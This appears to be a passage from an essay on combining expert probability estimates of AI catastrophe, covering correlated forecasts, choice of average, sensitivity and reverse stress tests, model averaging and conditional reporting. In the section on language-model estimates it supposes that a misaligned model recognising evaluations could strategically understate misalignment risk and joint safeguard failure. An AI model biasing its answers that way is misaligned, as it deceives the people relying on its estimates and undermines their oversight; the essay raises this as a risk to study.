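Bates then simulated 5,000 combinations of answers, picking a respondent at random for each of the six stages and multiplying their answers. The geometric mean of the results was about 1.6%. A single low answer causes most of the fall. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while replacing it with 100% raises the product to only 7.8%.

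A commenter on the essay objected that this procedure treats each person's answers as unrelated. People who are optimistic about one stage tend to be optimistic about the others, probably because they have a different picture of the world. If someone turns out to be wrong about the first stage, we should trust them less on the remaining five.

To see how much this matters, suppose there are two possibilities with equal credence: all six stages have a probability of 0.9, or all six have a probability of 0.3. The correct probability that all the stages happen is

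(0.9⁶ + 0.3⁶) / 2 = (53.1% + 0.07%) / 2 = 26.6%.

Averaging each stage's probability first gives 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7%. This is too low because, as with safeguards in series, it uses the same average at every stage, even though each stage that happens makes the higher stage probabilities more credible.

Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, but did not think it invalidated the method. Bates knew of no strong theoretical reason to expect any particular pair of stages to be closely related. The survey answers were more correlated than expected by chance, but mainly on the question of whether alignment is hard. The main conclusion also held when Bates merged the stages that seemed most closely related, leaving four stages.

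The survey had 42 respondents, so its correlation table could easily have missed correlations large enough to matter. With that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to be statistically significant. But if the logarithms of the six answers are equally variable, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of them doubles the variance of the logarithm of the product, compared with no correlation.

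Another commenter suggested a more direct test, which multiplies each respondent's own six answers without mixing in answers from other respondents. When Bates did this, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Bates thought the distortion was too large to dismiss, but not large enough to discredit the method when people's estimates differ by factors of ten.

### Which average to report

The dispute over correlation is easy to confuse with another about how to average the results. An arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. Bates instead took the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The two choices have separate effects:

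| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example, stages mixed | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Invented example, each set of six kept together | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Bates's survey, answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Bates's survey, each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

In the survey, keeping each person's answers together multiplies the arithmetic mean by 1.8 and the geometric mean by 1.4. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean multiplies the result by at least six. Most of the difference between 1.6% and 17.3% therefore comes from the choice of average and would remain even if the argument about correlation were settled.

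The right average depends on why the numbers differ. If the risk is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal probability, depending on some unknown fact about AI, the chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean, 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.0%, and anyone who bet at those odds would expect to lose money. The arithmetic mean is therefore correct for a marginal probability, which averages over everything that might be true.

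Combining different people's forecasts of the same event is a separate problem. A commenter on Bates's essay cited two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean, but made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Samotsvety used a geometric mean to combine forecasts of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster, and reported 2.6%. The arithmetic mean is 4.3%. If the forecasts differ mostly because of noise in the forecasters' judgement, 2.6% may well be the better forecast, but if each assumes a different theory about biology, and exactly one of the three theories is right with each equally likely, the probability is 4.3%.

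Disagreement about AI risk seems closer to the second case, because optimists and pessimists differ about how advanced AI would behave. Bates mildly preferred the geometric mean but thought the spread mattered more than any single average. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulated combinations and at least 50% in about 5% of them. Those shares also depend on mixing different people's estimates. A combination of one person's optimism about alignment and another's pessimism about control may describe a world that nobody in the survey considers likely.

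### When experts have read the same arguments

Agreement between experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose an estimator starts at 1% and three experts, who started there too, each tell her 10%. If each had found separate evidence, each piece would multiply her odds by 11, and all three would justify 93%. If all three had read the same essay, its evidence would count once and she should stop at 10%. If they shared only some of their evidence, as real experts do, the answer would lie between 10% and 93%.

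The same applies to averaging. If n experts' errors are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

experts whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, 30 experts are worth 1.9 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than two. Werner and colleagues report a study in which averaging more people's correlation estimates reduced the error, but averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

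The experts in the 2022 tournament had a lot in common. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading risk. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. The superforecasters are also a small social group, so their agreement calls for some caution too. Few people in either group changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

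Shared reading is especially likely to distort experts' estimates of dependence, because many people have thought about how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe but far fewer about how that risk is related to misuse. If one widely read essay claims that racing between developers increases both risks, 20 experts may repeat the claim without having checked it. Whoever collects the estimates should therefore record why each expert believes in a link, since five experts with different reasons provide better evidence than 20 with the same reason.

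### Estimates by language models

A language model can cheaply answer the hundreds of conditional questions that a large Bayesian network requires. Jackson and colleagues cite recent work which found that models role-playing experts can produce risk estimates highly correlated with those of real experts. They also accept that models may match or exceed people at some forecasting tasks. But another study they cite found that models were inconsistent with one another and biased towards situations well represented in their training data.

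A model has probably read the same essays and forecasts as the experts, so its agreement with them adds little evidence. Asking one model to answer as ten different experts mostly repeats one opinion. If the answers have an error correlation of 0.9, ten of them carry about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates. Using models from several developers should help somewhat, though they learn from much of the same text. A model's mistaken belief about a shared cause could also affect every entry in a large network, and the entries would still pass every coherence check.

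Jackson and colleagues point out a problem specific to AI risk, where the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. As models get better at recognising evaluations, their answers could become biased, perhaps strategically. A misaligned model that understated the risk from misalignment could also understate how likely its safeguards are to fail together. The error would then be largest in the worlds where the risk is highest, and asking more copies of the same model would not reveal it.

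Jackson and colleagues favor continuing to use models, but with human oversight and in structured exercises like those used with human experts. For estimating dependence, models are probably most useful for suggesting shared causes that the experts have overlooked and for finding contradictions in the experts' answers. An estimator can check the suggested causes and contradictions without trusting the models' probabilities.

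## Testing and reporting the total

Before publishing a total, an estimator should find out which assumptions affect it most. She can do this with a sensitivity test, changing one assumption at a time and recalculating the total. The assumptions to vary are each pathway's marginal probability and the dependence between pathways.

### Dependence first, then the marginals

To test dependence alone, she has to keep every pathway's marginal probability fixed. Suppose she raises the misalignment risk under weak governance from 28% to 34% in the two-state model. The marginal probability of misalignment would rise from 10% to 11.5%, so she must also lower the risk under strong governance from 4% to 2% to keep it at 10%.

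| Assumption about dependence | Total | All three | Total, marginals halved | Total, marginals doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested (lower bound on the total) | 10% | 4% | 5% | 20% |
| Two-state governance model | 17.6% | 0.127% | 9.4% | 30.8% |
| Independent | 18.8% | 0.024% | 9.7% | 35.2% |
| Mutually exclusive (upper bound) | 20% | 0 | 10% | 40% |

(In the two-state model, the last two columns halve or double each pathway's risk in both states.)

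Dependence can change the total by at most a factor of two, and switching between independence and the two-state model changes it by only 1.2 percentage points. Going from halved to doubled marginals more than triples the total in every row. It therefore makes sense for the estimator to spend more time on the marginals than on dependence, especially on the marginal for misalignment. Under independence, doubling that marginal alone raises the total to 27.8%, compared with 24.0% for governance failure and 22.2% for misuse.

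In practice, people disagree about the marginals by far more than this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who discussed their differences at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. No assumption about how three pathways are related could account for a difference that large.

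The earlier bounds showed that dependence can matter more than the marginals for the probability that all three catastrophes happen. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a similar example for AI agents that work in steps. With the measured correlation between errors at two steps, the chance that at least one step fails is 15% lower than under independence, but the chance that both fail is 6.7 times higher.

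Dependence also matters more for the total when there are many pathways. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous responses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Without an assumption about dependence, the experts' figures allow any total from 21.5%, their highest estimate for a single risk, to 100%.

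Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. An AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so a reader who multiplied the chances of avoiding each outcome would count some catastrophes twice.

### Averaging several models

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different structures and comparing or averaging their results. If exactly one model is right, an estimator can weight each result by the probability that its model is right. If she gives the two-state model a 95% chance of being right and the nested-pathways model 5%, her total is 17.2%, close to the two-state figure. But her probability of all three catastrophes rises from 0.127% to 0.32%, and most of the 0.32% comes from the nested-pathways model,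 which she considers unlikely.

Weather forecasters can base such weights on how well each model has predicted the weather, a method called Bayesian model averaging. Nobody can score models of AI catastrophe this way. *Multi-model ensembles for ecosystem prediction* (2017) also points out that the method implies that at least one model is correct.

Averaging can look more successful than it is. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains that an average beats the typical model partly because of algebra. Suppose two models give 10% and 20%, and the true figure is 30%. Their average, 15%, has a squared error of 225, while the models' squared errors average 250. The average does better on this measure even though both models are far too low and the second is closer to the true figure than the average is.

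When models share an assumption, similar totals are not evidence that the assumption is right. The independent and two-state calculations, for example, give similar totals largely because they use the same marginals. If the experts considered only strong governance when estimating those marginals, both totals would be wrong for the same reason.

Climate scientists have the same problem. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, argued that the spread of a set of climate models probably understated the real uncertainty because the models had defects in common. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the models typically spread around their own average by only

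σ√(1 − ρ).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the real uncertainty about each model is twice the visible spread among them. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) divides model error into a part common to all the models and a part unique to each. Averaging more models shrinks only the unique part. Someone estimating AI risk would therefore gain more from a second set of marginal probabilities, obtained from different people by a different method, than from a fifth way of combining the first set.

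### Working backwards from an unacceptable total

A reverse stress test starts from a bad result and works back to the assumptions that would produce it. *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes one that the European Central Bank ran with 110 banks in 2026. Each bank had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its core capital ratio by at least three percentage points. This ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets.

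Suppose a government considers any total above 30% unacceptable. With marginals of 4%, 10% and 6%, no form of dependence could produce a total that high, because the total cannot exceed their sum, 20%. To reach 30% in the two-state model, the estimator would have to raise the chance of weak governance from 25% to 57%, if she changed nothing else, or nearly double every pathway's risk in both states. She can then ask how plausible each change is. In the earlier network, governance is weak in 40% of futures with a race between developers, so a race alone would not raise the chance to 57%.

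According to the ECB, if only an extreme scenario can produce the bad result, the bank may be safe, or its model may respond too little to the scenario. An AI risk model that leaves out weak governance would also need extreme assumptions to reach 30%, so it could look reassuring.

Banks in the exercise also could not assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. Likewise, an AI estimator should not count on emergency measures that nobody has prepared. Many banks planned similar rescue actions, which may work less well if all the banks act at once. Teams studying misuse and misalignment could make the same mistake if each counted on the full attention of the same small government response unit.

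### Pathways nobody has listed

Adding a pathway can never lower the total if the other estimates stay the same. A total that covers only the listed pathways is therefore a lower bound, provided their marginals are not too high. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds. Lower bounds can help compare interventions, but they are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe enough.

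People tend not to notice when possible causes are missing. *Fault trees*, a psychological study from 1978, tested how people judge diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. People were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out, and they judged a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Adding an "all other" branch for the remaining causes helps only partly. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that when a branch is removed, people do not move all of its probability to "all other".

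An estimator should include an explicit allowance for unlisted pathways, even though its size is a guess, because omitting it assumes their probability is zero. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, and Ord's table includes 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, about 18% of the sum of his entries. If an estimator puts unlisted pathways at 9% under weak governance and 1% under strong governance, a marginal probability of 3%, the two-state total rises from 17.6% to 19.5%. If the unlisted pathways were unrelated to governance, the same 3% would raise it to 20.0%.

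### What dependence changes for decisions

Dependence can change which intervention looks best even when it hardly changes the total. In the two-state model, halving the chance of weak governance lowers the total from 17.6% to 12.7%. Halving the misalignment risk in both states lowers it to 13.5%, so improving governance looks slightly better.

An estimator who assumed independence and treated governance failure only as a pathway would reach the opposite ranking. Halving the 6% marginal probability of governance failure would lower her total from 18.8% to 16.2%, while halving that of misalignment would lower it to 14.3%. She would miss most of the benefit of better governance, which comes from also making misuse and misalignment less likely.

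Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models on the ranking of interventions may matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. Here, two models give similar totals but different rankings. The governance programme's lead is also fragile, because the programme would fall slightly behind if it cut the chance of weak governance to 15% instead of 12.5%.

The comparison leaves out cost, feasibility, delay and side effects. If the governance programme cost twice as much as the misalignment programme, it would prevent about 2.4 points of risk for the same money that would prevent 4 points through the misalignment programme. Saeri and colleagues likewise did not ask what mitigations would cost or how well particular ones would work. Their experts expected pragmatic precautions to reduce the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 10 percentage points, but the study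 cannot show whether this risk is easier to reduce or started higher.

The programmes' effects also overlap. Once the chance of weak governance has been halved, adding the misalignment programme lowers the total from 12.7% to 9.7%, a reduction of 3 percentage points instead of 4.

Manski describes the minimax-regret rule as an alternative to averaging models when nobody knows which one is right. An option's regret under a model is how much worse it does than the best option under that model, and the rule is to pick the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose weak governance might cause the danger, or an arms race might cause both the weak governance and the danger, in which case the governance programme would achieve nothing. The worst-case regret is then 4 points for the governance programme and 0.9 points for the misalignment programme, so the misalignment programme is the minimax-regret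 choice. A planner who gave the arms-race explanation only a 5% chance could reasonably prefer the governance programme.

### One total or several conditional figures

An estimator can publish the probability of catastrophe under each of several conditions instead of a single total. In the two-state model, the probabilities are 46.9% if governance is weak and 7.8% if it is strong. A reader who thinks weak and strong governance are equally likely can calculate a total of 27.3%.

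Conditional figures also make a forecast easier to update, because readers can see how much to revise it when a condition is met. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

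The experts also put the risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and at 0.4% if it did but safeguards on AI models and DNA orders were in place. From these two figures, a government can see how much the experts think the safeguards would reduce the risk, which it could not see from a single total.

Experts can say in advance how they would respond to new evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of a trial of AI help with laboratory work. They expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if the repeat showed a fivefold improvement from AI.

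Sienicki and Sienicki go further and give no probability of extinction, partly because evidence for one step in a pathway does not establish the other steps. They prefer to identify intermediate quantities that researchers can measure. Manski criticises the "incredible certitude" of precise predictions that rest on weak assumptions, and favours reporting bounds. He notes that climate modellers combine their results into one projection partly because they believe policymakers require it.

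There is still a good case for the single figure. A government needs to know the total risk when one decision affects every pathway, and a list of conditional probabilities does not give it that. If the estimator gives no probabilities for the conditions, an advocate of slowing down can quote 46.9% and an opponent can quote 7.8%, both correctly and from the same model.

The best report therefore gives the total, the conditional figures and the probability of each condition, with a range for the marginal probabilities, so that readers can recalculate the total. Some details may have to stay private, because identifying the weakest safeguard precisely could help an attacker. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies.

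### Questions to ask about a published total

| Question | Sign of a bad answer |
|---|---|
| What event does the figure describe, and by when? | It mixes extinction with lesser disasters, or has no end date |
| Does each pathway's estimate cover every state of the world? | The experts answered for the future they thought likeliest |
| Could one catastrophe count under two pathways? | There is no rule for mixed cases |
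| Why are the pathways related, or unrelated? | The estimator added or multiplied without giving a reason |
| How likely are the safeguards to fail together? | The estimator multiplied failure rates from separate tests |
| How much does the total change if the inputs change? | It has a decimal place but no range |
| What allowance is there for unlisted pathways? | There is none, and the estimator calls the total a worst case |
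| Why do the models or experts agree? | They used the same inputs or read the same arguments |

Many well-known estimates do not clearly define the event or give a date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several of them together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither quotation includes a date. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A respondent who answered 10% and thought such AI had an even chance of arriving would put the risk from it at 5%. Averaging these estimates would not give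 the probability of any specific event.
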